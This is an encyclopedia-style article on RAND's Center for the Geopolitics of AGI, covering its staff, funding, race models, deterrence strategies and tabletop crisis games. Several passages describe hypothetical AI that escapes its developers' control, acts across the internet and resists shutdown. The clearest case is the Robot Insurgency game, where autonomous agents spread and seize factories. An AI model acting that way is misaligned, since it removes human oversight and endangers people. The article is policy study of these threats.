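# RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence

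## Origins, staff and funding of the center

The Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence is a research center at RAND, a nonprofit, nonpartisan American organization that studies public policy, mostly on commission from governments. The center studies how artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human thinking, could disrupt relations between states if anyone builds it. It writes for the officials and executives who would have to respond.

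The center is part of RAND Global and Emerging Risks (GER), one of RAND's research divisions. GER's mission is to help decisionmakers with "consequential challenges to civilization and global security", which RAND says include advances in AI, biological threats, climate change and growing strategic competition. GER also has separate centers on AI and security, on China and on US grand strategy, whose subjects overlap with the AGI center's.

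AGI has no settled definition, even inside the center. *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, the project's statement of purpose by Mitre and Predd, defines it as "human-level or superhuman-level cognition across a wide variety of tasks". *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) similarly defines it as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all tasks that matter to an economy or a military. For its mathematical model, however, the paper also requires AGI to be a discontinuous change from existing AI, with payoffs materially different from those of current systems. AI that improved gradually until it matched people at nearly everything would meet Mitre and Predd's definition but might never meet this additional requirement.

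*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), came out of a joint project with Perry World House, a global affairs center at the University of Pennsylvania. Its editors let each outside contributor choose a definition of AGI. Most defined it as a system that does a general range of valuable tasks at or above human level, with some autonomy.

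Mitre and Predd do not forecast when AGI will come. They treat it as a technically credible possibility and argue that if the United States assumes AGI won't happen and it does, the country will be "intellectually bankrupt" when it most needs ideas. This is a decent argument for doing some research under almost any view of timelines, but it is less help in deciding how much research to do, or how urgently, which depends on how likely AGI is. The center has stayed cautious about whether AGI will come. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, November 2026) still describes it as hypothetical.

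### From initiative to center

Mitre and Predd say RAND launched the Geopolitics of AGI Initiative in December 2023. They gave it a single question to answer, "How should the U.S. government respond to the potential emergence of AGI?", and deliberately chose a mixed staff that included technologists, diplomats, economists and philosophers.

By mid-2025 the Initiative was part of RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP), which studied technologies with both civilian and military uses. TASP was one of GER's two original centers. A July 2025 job advertisement, RAND's *AI Policy Research Resident*, lists "Geopolitics of AGI" as one of two TASP teams looking for staff. Kreps and colleagues' September 2025 collection also places the Initiative within TASP.

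On October 1, 2025, RAND merged TASP with the Meselson Center, which worked on biological threats, to form the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology (RAND CAST). The AGI researchers ended up outside the merged center. Abraham and colleagues carried out their study in a separate Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence, which reports directly to GER. RAND announced the study as new in its policy newsletter of December 4, 2025, *The Race to AGI*.

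RAND gives no founding date for the center and seems never to have announced its launch, but its publications suggest a date of autumn 2025. A more exact date is hard to infer because RAND kept using the old name alongside the new one. Its web summaries of two game reports from October 14 and October 22, 2025 credit the Initiative, as does its blurb for a webinar by Mitre and Predd that it posted in February 2026. The Initiative probably became a center in its own right when its parent dissolved. The central question, the leading people and nearly all the named donors stayed the same.

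### What the center produces

RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page groups the center's work under three headings. "Framing the challenge" covers where people who disagree about timelines, capabilities and risks could still agree about real-world consequences. "Strategy" covers how to keep countries secure and their relations stable on the way to AGI and once it exists. "Planning and preparedness" covers what governments need to plan for now.

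By November 2026, RAND's *Research and Commentary* listing for the center had 75 items. The research reports, which go through peer review, carry the most weight. Abraham and colleagues thank two named reviewers in theirs, an economist at RAND and a professor of economics and computer science at Northwestern University. RAND also publishes shorter perspectives that argue for a position, in a series called Expert Insights. The Perry World House papers appeared in that series, and the editors checked only their spelling and consistency.

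The Substack newsletter is the least formal of the center's publications. Mitre and Predd introduced it as an experiment, a place to share hypotheses and ideas faster than RAND usually publishes, and as a complement to the longer research. Readers should probably trust a claim in a research report more than the same claim in a Substack post, though both carry RAND's name.

The center also commissions papers from outsiders and brings experts from government, business and universities together in person. It has run hundreds of simulated AI crises, called the Day After AGI games, for policymakers and others.

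### Who runs it

Joel Predd directs the center. According to a speaker biography for a May 2025 event at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, he is an engineer who has worked at RAND since 2006. From 2018 until early 2022, the biography says, he ran RAND's Acquisition and Technology Policy Center, which researched force planning, weapons acquisition and supply chains for the Pentagon and the military commands. The event, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, took its title from Mitre and Predd's list of the dangers AGI poses to US security. RAND still listed Predd as director in July 2026.

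His deputy is Emma Borden, the associate director. Borden worked in the Pentagon's policy office from 2021 to 2025, where her posts included principal director for Russia, Ukraine and Eurasia, according to her RAND staff profile, *Emma Borden*. Before that she worked on the Middle East at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and on foreign policy and defense for Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, according to CNAS's *Emma Borden* page.

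Jim Mitre, the other founding figure, was the first head of GER, which made him the executive responsible for the Initiative. His earlier career was in defense planning. He spent more than a decade at the Department of Defense, where he was executive director of the 2018 National Defense Strategy and later advised the deputy secretary on data and AI. He became RAND's senior vice president and chief research officer on January 12, 2026 (RAND, 2026). In that job he leads all of RAND's research in the United States, sets its priorities and upholds its standards of quality and independence. This gives the center a senior executive who is sympathetic to its work, but it is also a little awkward, since the person in charge of those standards helped to start the project and has written some of its main papers.

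Matan Chorev took over GER on March 12, 2026. According to RAND (2026), he had joined RAND a year earlier as the division's deputy director, after serving as principal deputy director of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, which does the department's long-range planning.

Of the four people with the most say over the center, three came from senior posts at the Pentagon or the State Department, and the fourth had spent years on research for the Pentagon. None of their biographies includes a job at a company that builds frontier AI models. Their backgrounds fit a center that studies what the US government should do, and may help explain why so much of its work concerns rivalry with China, deterrence and crisis management. For technical expertise, the center relies on its researchers and the outsiders it convenes.

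Those researchers fall loosely into two groups, one of which writes mainly about strategy. Karl Mueller wrote a paper on averting attacks against AGI projects for the Perry World House collection. He and David Frelinger then wrote *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). Edward Geist co-wrote *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026) with Predd, James Baker, Benjamin Boudreaux and Matt Chessen. Abraham and colleagues thank Mueller, Frelinger and Geist as fellow members of the center, along with the economic researcher Tobias Sytsma, Zachary Burdette and several others.

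The second group works on the games. Gregory Smith, a policy analyst with a law degree from Columbia, appears most consistently in its work. Lawfare's *Gregory Smith* profile lists his interests as AI governance and competition between great powers. He wrote up the first scenario with Predd and Chessen in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (2025), and a second with Boudreaux, Predd and Michael Vermeer in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025). Anton Shenk took over the lead in 2026. Shenk, Smith and Richard Girven co-wrote *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026) with Chessen and Barbara Del Castello, and the same three worked with Sytsma on the November 2026 report about economic crises. Chessen, Boudreaux and Predd belong to both groups, so the people who interpret what players did in a game have often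 already argued in print about what governments ought to do.

### Where the money comes from

Most of RAND's work starts when a client, usually a government agency, commissions and pays for a project. In fiscal year 2025 RAND had revenue of $469.7 million, excluding subcontracts and research it initiated itself. About 71% of that revenue came from US federal agencies, according to RAND's *How We're Funded*. The largest single line, $82.1 million, was for the Office of the Secretary of War (until 2025, of Defense) and other national security agencies. Contributions and foundation money together made up about 19%.

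RAND describes the center's research as "independently initiated", which means that no client ordered it. RAND chose the subject and pays for the work from its operating income and from gifts. In general, RAND argues that such funding allows research on questions too big, too complex or too new for clients to take on, and AGI in late 2023 was plausibly one of them. The drawback is that the center has to find its own audience, whereas a commissioned study has at least one official waiting for it. This is presumably part of the reason the center puts so much effort into games and meetings.

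Kreps and colleagues' collection lists the Initiative's donors as of September 2025. They were:

- Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving
- Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which Open Philanthropy advises
- Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer who funds a good deal of work on AI risk
- Longview and Founders Pledge, which advise wealthy donors
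- DALHAP Investments, Ergo Impact and the Swedish foundation Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse

A few months later, Abraham and colleagues list the same donors except Tallinn. RAND names no donors for the November 2026 game report. It credits its own resources, which it says include operating income, unrestricted gifts and payouts from its long-term investment fund.

It is unclear how much any of these donors gave to the AGI work, because the public records are for broader grants, which can't be added up to get the center's budget. The grant closest to the AGI work is a $6 million gift in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* record. It was formally for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion, and he allocated it to TASP, the Initiative's home until the merger. Matheny also had discretion over an earlier gift of $10.5 million, made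 in October 2023, two months before the Initiative began, and listed in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* record. He received another $2.5 million to spend at his discretion in May 2025 and divided it among several projects, including a China research center and a technology policy training program, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*.

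RAND's rule for this funding is that donors and grantors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations". It supports the rule with ordinary safeguards. It screens projects for conflicts of interest, requires staff to disclose them, reviews its publications for quality and discloses who paid. These are real constraints, and publishing the donors' names at least lets outsiders look for a pattern. But the assurance is RAND's own, and its wording covers what researchers conclude without addressing who decides what they study.

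Gifts to RAND can be hard to distinguish from commissions. RAND separates unrestricted gifts, which it can use as it likes, from directed gifts, which are given for a specific purpose. For fiscal year 2025, it lists Longview under unrestricted gifts and Tallinn under directed gifts. DALHAP Investments, a donor to the AGI work, also appears among the private-sector funders that commissioned projects from RAND that year, though RAND does not say which projects. A donor who believes that advanced AI is dangerous may be able to influence research just by funding work on the question, without interfering with its conclusions. Open Philanthropy categorized its $6 million gift under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". Critics in Washington have emphasized connections like these. Government clients also shape the agenda, and more directly, because they pay RAND to study questions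 they choose.

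## The five security problems and the strategies proposed for the AGI race

Mitre and Predd set out their five hard problems in a February 2025 RAND paper, and several of RAND's later papers on AGI use its terms. Mitre summarized the list for a Senate subcommittee a month later. He asked the senators what the government would do if an AI lab announced a model that could, at the touch of a button, do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers.

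### The five problems

A wonder weapon is a capability that appears suddenly and gives its first owner a decisive military advantage. Mitre's example is an AGI so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's cyberdefenses that its owner could wipe out the enemy's ability to retaliate in cyberspace. That would upset the military balance, and the hope of getting such a weapon first would speed up the race.

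The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI could do the same to nuclear weapons. He argues in his paper for Kreps and colleagues' Perry World House collection that it won't allow a reliable disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power, or a perfect defense against one. An attacker could not test such a complicated operation in the real world, and the defender could use decoys, act unpredictably or disconnect its systems from networks. If Fearon is right, even a country with an enormous AGI-driven lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. His argument makes the wonder weapon problem much less convincing, but it mostly doesn't affect Mitre's cyber example.

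AGI could also shift the balance of power without producing a single decisive weapon. Mitre argues from military history that adopting a technology well tends to matter more than inventing it. A country could build AGI first and still lose ground to a rival whose armed forces used it better. AGI used at scale might shift the advantage between hiding and searching, between large numbers and precision, or between decentralized and centralized command, in either direction.

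AGI might also empower nonexperts by acting as what Mitre calls a "malicious mentor" that explains each step of making a dangerous weapon, such as virulent malware. He concedes that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as building one, but he worries that AI agents could also do some of the practical work. Fearon considers this the more serious danger, along with AI-driven campaigns to undermine societies from within.

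The fourth problem is artificial entities with agency. Mitre describes an AGI with advanced programming skills that escapes its developers' control and acts on its own across the internet. If its goals differ from what its designers intended, it could do harm. In the extreme case, those goals would give it a reason to resist being switched off.

The last problem, instability, comes from the race itself. Leaders who believe a rival is about to gain a decisive lead might start an arms buildup or strike first, even if they are mistaken. Mitre seems to think war is unlikely. He later co-wrote an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* called "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't".

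The list rests on reasoning and historical analogy, and Mitre gave the senators no probabilities. He suggested using it as a rubric to check how the next National Defense Strategy dealt with each problem. This is a demanding test because progress on one problem may make another worse, as Mitre stressed in a June 2025 talk.

Suppose the US government, worried about wonder weapons, starts a crash program to reach AGI before China. The instability problem is that Chinese leaders can see the program but not how close it is to success, so they have a reason to consider sabotaging it before it is too late. The program's managers are also under pressure to skip safety tests, which makes them more likely to lose control of what they build. If they slow down to do the tests, they give up some of the lead the program was meant to gain. Mitre and Predd's list shows this trade-off, but a government can't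 use it to decide how much instability to accept in return for a lead.

### Planning without a definition

One objection is that AGI is too ill-defined to plan around. In September 2026 OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive said that AGI had arrived, but two months later the center was still calling it hypothetical. The executives and the center may agree about what current systems can do and disagree only about what the term means.

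Mitre and Predd accept that the threshold may be unknowable, but argue that increasingly advanced AI will transform economies and militaries whether or not anyone can say when companies have crossed it. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025), Chorev and Predd add that national security leaders rarely get to choose their crises. George W. Bush planned to reduce America's commitments abroad until the September 11 attacks, and revolutions across the Arab world pulled Barack Obama back into the Middle East. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) similarly examines competition between the United States and China without judging whether or when AGI will emerge.

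This reply is good for some purposes, since a government can prepare for a model that helps amateurs make pathogens without deciding whether to call it AGI. It is much weaker for any strategy that needs a trigger. A country that means to reach AGI first, or to attack a rival that is about to, has to know what counts as AGI.

### When racing makes sense

The center's most formal work on the race is the game-theory study by Abraham and colleagues. They imagine two identical countries that each choose, once and at the same time, between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one country will get AGI first. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance. Four quantities decide the rest:

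- *A* is the payoff to the country that gets AGI first.
- *B* is the payoff to the other country, which adopts the technology later.
- *x* is the chance that a country at the baseline pace beats one that accelerates. It is always below 0.5.
- *c* is the cost of the added danger. Both countries pay it if either one accelerates.

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) to it. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when this gain is larger than the cost:

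(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

In a prisoner's dilemma, which two mathematicians devised at RAND in 1950, each side does better by defecting (here, accelerating AGI development) no matter what the other does, yet both would be better off if neither defected.

The paper gives no numbers for this, so the ones here are invented to make it easier to follow. If *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3, the gain from accelerating alone is 0.2 × 60, or 12. The table gives one country's expected payoff when the danger is small (*c* = 5) and when it is large (*c* = 20).

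| Its own pace | Its rival's pace | Payoff if *c* = 5 | Payoff if *c* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 70 | 70 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 77 | 62 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 53 | 38 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 65 | 50 |

When *c* is 5, a country gets a higher payoff by accelerating, whether its rival keeps to the baseline pace (77 against 70) or accelerates (65 against 53). Both countries therefore accelerate and get 65 each, though they would get 70 each if both kept to the baseline. When *c* is 20, a country that accelerates alone gets 62 instead of 70, so neither gains by leaving a shared baseline pace. But if one country accelerates, the other does better by following (50 against 38). This is a coordination game, in which restraint and racing are both stable, and the countries need some way to settle on restraint.

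Because *x* lies between 0 and 0.5, the gain from accelerating alone is always less than half the gap between *A* and *B*. Restraint can therefore be stable, and the dilemma avoided, even if the danger is much smaller than the prize for coming first.

No value of *c*, however large, makes it sensible to hold back against a rival who is already racing, because the country incurs *c* either way and might as well try to win. This follows from an assumption that a single racing country creates the full danger by itself. If a second racer in the example raised *c* by more than 12, holding back would be the better response even to a rival who raced. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing this assumption would change the game. The result helps explain why they emphasize verification so much, since a country that can't check what its rival is doing has to worry that the rival is already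 racing.

They also build a version in which the countries choose again and again until AGI arrives, collecting smaller returns from ordinary AI progress along the way. If *p* is the chance that AGI doesn't arrive in a given round, *C* is each country's return when both hold back, and *F* is the return to one that accelerates alone, then restraint is stable when

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*

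In the example with *c* = 5, the middle term is 7. Holding back has to return about 0.8 more per round than racing if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, and 7 more if it has a 50% chance. So within the dilemma, restraint gets harder as AGI gets closer. Restraint also requires racing to be less profitable in the meantime, and companies that make money from each new model might find that hard to believe. Threats can relax this condition. If each country threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does, and AGI is distant enough, mutual restraint only has to return more than mutual racing.

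Abraham and colleagues call their model "mathematically neutral", and it does let people with different views of the danger argue in the same terms. But it can't show which game the United States and China are in, because nobody knows the values of *A*, *B* or *c*. It also assumes that both governments have the same information and the same opinion of the risks, when disagreement over the risks is a large part of the problem. And it assumes a single winner and a discontinuous prize, which anyone who expects AI to improve gradually would not consider neutral.

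Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, gives the two countries another option, sabotage. In the simplest version of the model, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated rounds and preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the competition worse. In the earlier study, by contrast, repetition is one of the things that can rescue cooperation. Both studies find that fear of a shared disaster could make cooperation possible. In Root's model, this happens when the dangers of misuse, misalignment and proliferation accumulate over time, which could give both countries a reason to cooperate on nonproliferation.

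In August 2025, RAND's Michael Chase and William Marcellino examined the incentives that each of the five hard problems creates for the United States and China. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, they found strong incentives to compete but also areas where both countries would gain from working together.

The winner does not have to be a country. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) describe eight possible futures in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a study from the Initiative's parent center rather than the Initiative itself. One actor leads development in four of these futures, and several actors race closely in the rest. Within each group, AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because something halts its development. For instance, in "The AGI Coup", a single project leaves both the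 United States and its adversaries with less power, and in "Mushroom Cloud Computing", a war stops development.

Pavel and colleagues revised the scenarios after 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts. They chose extreme outcomes over likely ones, so the eight futures are prompts for planners rather than forecasts. Perhaps most usefully, they question whether a US technical lead would become a geopolitical one, as it does in their optimistic scenario, because a fast follower might get most of the benefits. In the race model, *A* would then be barely larger than *B*, leaving little reason to race.

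Two contributors to the Perry World House collection disagree about whether speed is dangerous. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the riskiest time is the period before AGI, when states can't tell what their rivals have, and that a faster, more open race might shorten it. Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety, and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. He expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open as well as fast, but a government that thinks it is in a race for survival has strong reasons to hide what it is doing.

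### Sabotage, reassurance and resilience

The best-known proposal for keeping the race from ending in war came from outside RAND. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that no great power can let a rival alone get superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Each power would therefore deter its rivals from seeking dominance by threatening sabotage, which could range from covertly spoiling training runs to physically destroying data centers.

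MAIM is partly a prediction. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, its proponents expect it to become the default state of affairs as governments recognize the stakes.

Michael Mazarr and two RAND colleagues responded with a critique, which Mazarr later summarized in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They say the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would be too poor to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A country might also rush to superintelligence before it was attacked and then be able to block the attack. Worst of all, each side would watch the other in near paranoia, ready to strike on ambiguous evidence.

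Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War nuclear deterrence, which worked because neither side could strike first without suffering retaliation, whereas MAIM would keep both sides permanently prepared to strike first.

MAIM's defenders reply in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that spying on rivals' AI projects and preparing cyberattacks against them is what intelligence agencies and cyber commands do anyway. They also say that the RAND critics mistake self-defense for aggression, since a bid for dominance through superintelligence can itself be an act of war. The first point is a fair answer to the claim about hundreds of targets, which applies much better to missiles than to covert sabotage, but it doesn't solve the problem of knowing when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary, makes this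 the main objection. It looks like MAIM's weakest point, because the ability to sabotage a project is of limited use to a government that can't tell whether the project is about to succeed.

Karl Mueller's chapter in the Perry World House collection has the opposite goal of preventing attacks on AGI projects. He sorts the options into three groups familiar from deterrence theory. A state can make an attack unlikely to succeed by hardening or hiding its facilities. It can threaten to retaliate, though this works poorly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to blame. It can also make peace more attractive, for example by being more transparent or sharing technology. The center's later strategies rely heavily on protection, with some reassurance.

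Mazarr's own alternative, written for a center project and published on its Substack, is called Resilient Equilibrium. It assumes that superintelligence will come in many small steps, arrive in some fields long before others, and take years to turn into usable power. There would then be no single moment at which one country could seize control, and the greater danger would be a growing series of separate harms, such as engineered pathogens, attacks on infrastructure and AI systems that escape control. He proposes four measures:

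- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development.
- The United States would collect much better intelligence on foreign AI progress and on signs of misuse or loss of control.
- It would keep investing enough in AI to avoid falling decisively behind.
- It would make society more resilient, by dispersing and defending AI infrastructure, improving cybersecurity and preparing to recover from disasters.

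Mazarr considers the last of these the most important. It is also the most robust, since better cybersecurity and disaster recovery are worth having under almost any view of AGI. The strategy's weakest point is its assumption that progress will be gradual and that leaders will notice. Mazarr admits that a single, profound threshold could change everything, and that leaders might act on the mere belief in one. The promises would then be hardest to keep. Beijing may also see heavy American investment in AI as racing, whatever Washington calls it.

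Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout, another strategy from the center's researchers, is meant to work however AGI arrives. They think an all-out race is dangerous because it rests on the expectation that whoever gets AGI first will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They would have the United States prepare to withstand the transition rather than try to win the race or slow it. It would do this by making the American AI industry hard to disrupt and developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons as they evolve. Like Mazarr, they draw on what stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

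Rideout addresses wonder weapons and instability well. It is less useful if the danger is an American AI that escapes its developers' control, because resilience against China would not necessarily help and the strategy does nothing to limit the pace of development. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy would also be difficult to carry out, because it tries to counter capabilities that don't exist yet, and a rival could easily mistake some of the countermeasures for preparations to attack.

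In their chapter for Perry World House, political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe put more faith in rules. They think ordinary arms control would fail because military and civilian AI are often the same thing, so inspectors would have to go through both countries' military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI through watermarks, separate hardware or special safety protocols. Companies would join to win government business and avoid being shut out of markets. Distinguishing the two would make some inspection possible. But a state gains most from disguising a military system as a civilian one when the system is most valuable, which is when the cartel would need the state to comply.

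In *Finding Common Ground*, Predd and colleagues at the center argue that humanity needs two things to benefit from AI. One is a set of conditions under which people can live alongside AI and still have meaningful control over their lives. The other is a global security architecture that would keep rival powers stable enough for anyone to build those conditions. The first depends on the second, which gives people who worry mostly about AI itself a reason to care about relations between states. As a strategy, though, it is the least complete of the four from RAND, because supporters of MAIM and of Rideout could both accept the two prerequisites and still disagree about whether to threaten China's data centers.

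## The Day After AGI games: how they are run and what they found

The center's strategies are plans that a government could adopt before anyone builds AGI, but its games start from the expectation that the US government mostly won't do so. Smith and colleagues argue that AGI's effects could be so large, and are so hard to foresee in detail, that the government probably can't deal with them mainly by making policy in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises and specific incidents that force officials to respond. A government can still prepare for these, as it does for other emergencies, by working out beforehand what it would need to know and be able to do.

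Games are a reasonable tool for this because researchers don't need to know in advance which parts of a problem matter. The players show what matters to them by what they ask and argue about. The center's mathematical model of the race, by contrast, works only after someone has decided what to include in it.

### An old RAND method

The games are a shortened version of a RAND format from the early 1990s. In *"The Day After..." Study*, Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993) examined how the United States should respond to the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cold War. They ran four series of exercises for the Air Force, with more than 200 participants from government agencies, Congress, the military, the press and Washington research organizations. Teams faced scenarios in which someone used nuclear weapons and drew up options for an imaginary president. The exercises started with a disaster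 to get people thinking about what they should have done the day before.

Millot and his coauthors called the project exploratory and said it was meant to survey the thinking of Washington's policy community. It did this fairly well, partly because the scenarios differed. Most players leaned toward military action when a nuclear-armed state threatened American interests in Korea or the Middle East, but most preferred to stay out when central control over the Soviet arsenal broke down or two South Asian states fought a nuclear war.

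RAND then used the method to study cyberwar. Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996), in *Strategic Information Warfare*, describe a game about a conflict between Iran and the United States that they ran six times in the first half of 1995. The players, from government and the telecommunications and information industries, concluded that the country might not know when it was under attack, or by whom. They also wanted someone in the president's office to take charge. Players of the AGI games again raised the problem of recognizing an attack and identifying the attacker 30 years later.

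The AGI version takes two hours and requires no preparation so that the center can repeat it with many different groups. RAND runs the games on a platform it calls Infinite Potential. Because the games are short, only some include the step where players work backward to what could have prevented the crisis.

### Inside Robot Insurgency

Robot Insurgency shows how a game works. Ten to 16 people play the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level meeting of the National Security Council. A facilitator plays the national security advisor and runs the meeting. Each player represents the interests of an assigned office, but doesn't have to imitate anyone who has held it. The game is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

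In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a major cyberattack against self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the country, and there are reports of similar attacks worldwide. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players ask questions, discuss options that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and settle on advice for the president.

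The second turn takes place a week later. The players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems around the world, and have begun taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, and their motives are unknown. The players revise their advice, and the facilitator asks them what they now think of their decisions in the first turn.

Throughout the game, a notetaker looks for three things:

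- Issues are the judgments on which the players' advice depends, such as who launched the attack.
- Capabilities are the tools they wish the government had, such as a way to shut down infected robots.
- Playbooks are the response plans they think someone should have written and tested beforehand.

RAND analysts compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario and write an after-action report. The notetakers record what a discussion implies as well as what players explicitly request, so a report can include a capability that no player directly asked for. This leaves the analysts a good deal of discretion.

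Smith and colleagues ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Every group spent part of the first turn discussing who was behind the attack, because the possible answers called for incompatible responses. If it was China, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also keep China from moving on Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks.

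Players therefore looked for steps that would make sense no matter who was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and making plans to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

All four groups also wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could. Private companies own most of these systems, and many of the robots may come from abroad. Players didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or how switching them off would affect the economy. Some thought shutdown switches would have to be physically built into the machines, since an attacker could compromise a switch that relied on software. Two groups discussed the risks such switches would pose to security and civil rights.

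In the second turn, every group wanted to counterattack, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. One group noticed that nearly everything it had recommended required officials to coordinate over telecommunications that the agents had probably compromised. Every group thought it would help to have a back channel to Beijing that both governments had set up before the crisis.

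They had more trouble deciding what to tell the public. Some players wanted civilians to help by destroying machines that might be dangerous. Others said vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery and could make the crisis worse. The two groups that discussed this agreed only that the government would need a good message.

Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once the agents had spread as far as they do in the second turn. If that is right, a better-run Principals Committee meeting wouldn't help much, and most of the benefit would have to come from work done years earlier.

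### What the other scenarios found

The center's after-action reports on the other scenarios use the same three categories. The table gives the number of games behind four of its reports.

| Scenario | Report published | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | October 14, 2025 | 6 |
| Robot Insurgency | October 22, 2025 | 4 |
| Viral Uplift | April 6, 2026 | 10 |
| Economic Crisis, and Business and Civil Society | November 16, 2026 | 26 |

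Two Moonshots is about the race with China. Players first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has reached what it considers AGI and asks the US government for support.

Predd and colleagues found that players' advice depended on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Players who expected a lasting advantage were more willing to take aggressive steps and bypass the government's normal procedures, even at some risk to stability between the United States and China. Players who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. The center's strategists take roughly the same positions in print, so the players seem to have repeated the existing debate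 without resolving it.

The players agreed on what they were missing, which may be the more useful result. They couldn't tell whether China's 12-month timeline was realistic or whether the company's claim was true, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims itself. They also wanted a framework for dealing with AI companies in place before one asked for help. Many favored more investment and looser energy regulation to speed up American development, and some suggested giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

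Viral Uplift had 119 players across its ten games, including senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. The scenario begins with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus that causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups try to acquire similar weapons. Shenk and colleagues report that players disagreed about whether AI had transformed the biological threat or just intensified it, and about whether the government should restrict AI models or focus on the people likely to misuse them. Players also worried that restrictions could harm science and business.

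Their highest priority was better disease surveillance and early warning. This is probably the easiest recommendation in the series to accept, because it doesn't depend on settling the argument about AI. Health agencies need to detect outbreaks quickly whether they start in a laboratory or a market.

The November 2026 report covers the most games. Sytsma and three coauthors combined two scenarios that the center ran between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could put whole categories of workers out of work and overwhelm existing safety nets. The scenarios also raised the possibility that the public would stop seeing institutions as legitimate and that people would lose technical control of AI.

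*Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, an earlier study by Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), examines what companies and charities could do about this. It draws on five RAND tabletop exercises, interviews and a literature review. It recommends, for example, that AI developers set up formal routes for escalating safety concerns, that large customers and insurers make safety a condition of doing business, and that employers and unions plan for displaced workers. The games are only one of its three sources, so the study depends less than the after-action reports on what happened to come up in a two-hour discussion.

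### Counting the games

RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page gives the number of simulations as "hundreds" and doesn't break it down by scenario, date or type of player. The four reports in the table cover 46 simulations, which is less than a quarter of the total if "hundreds" means at least 200.

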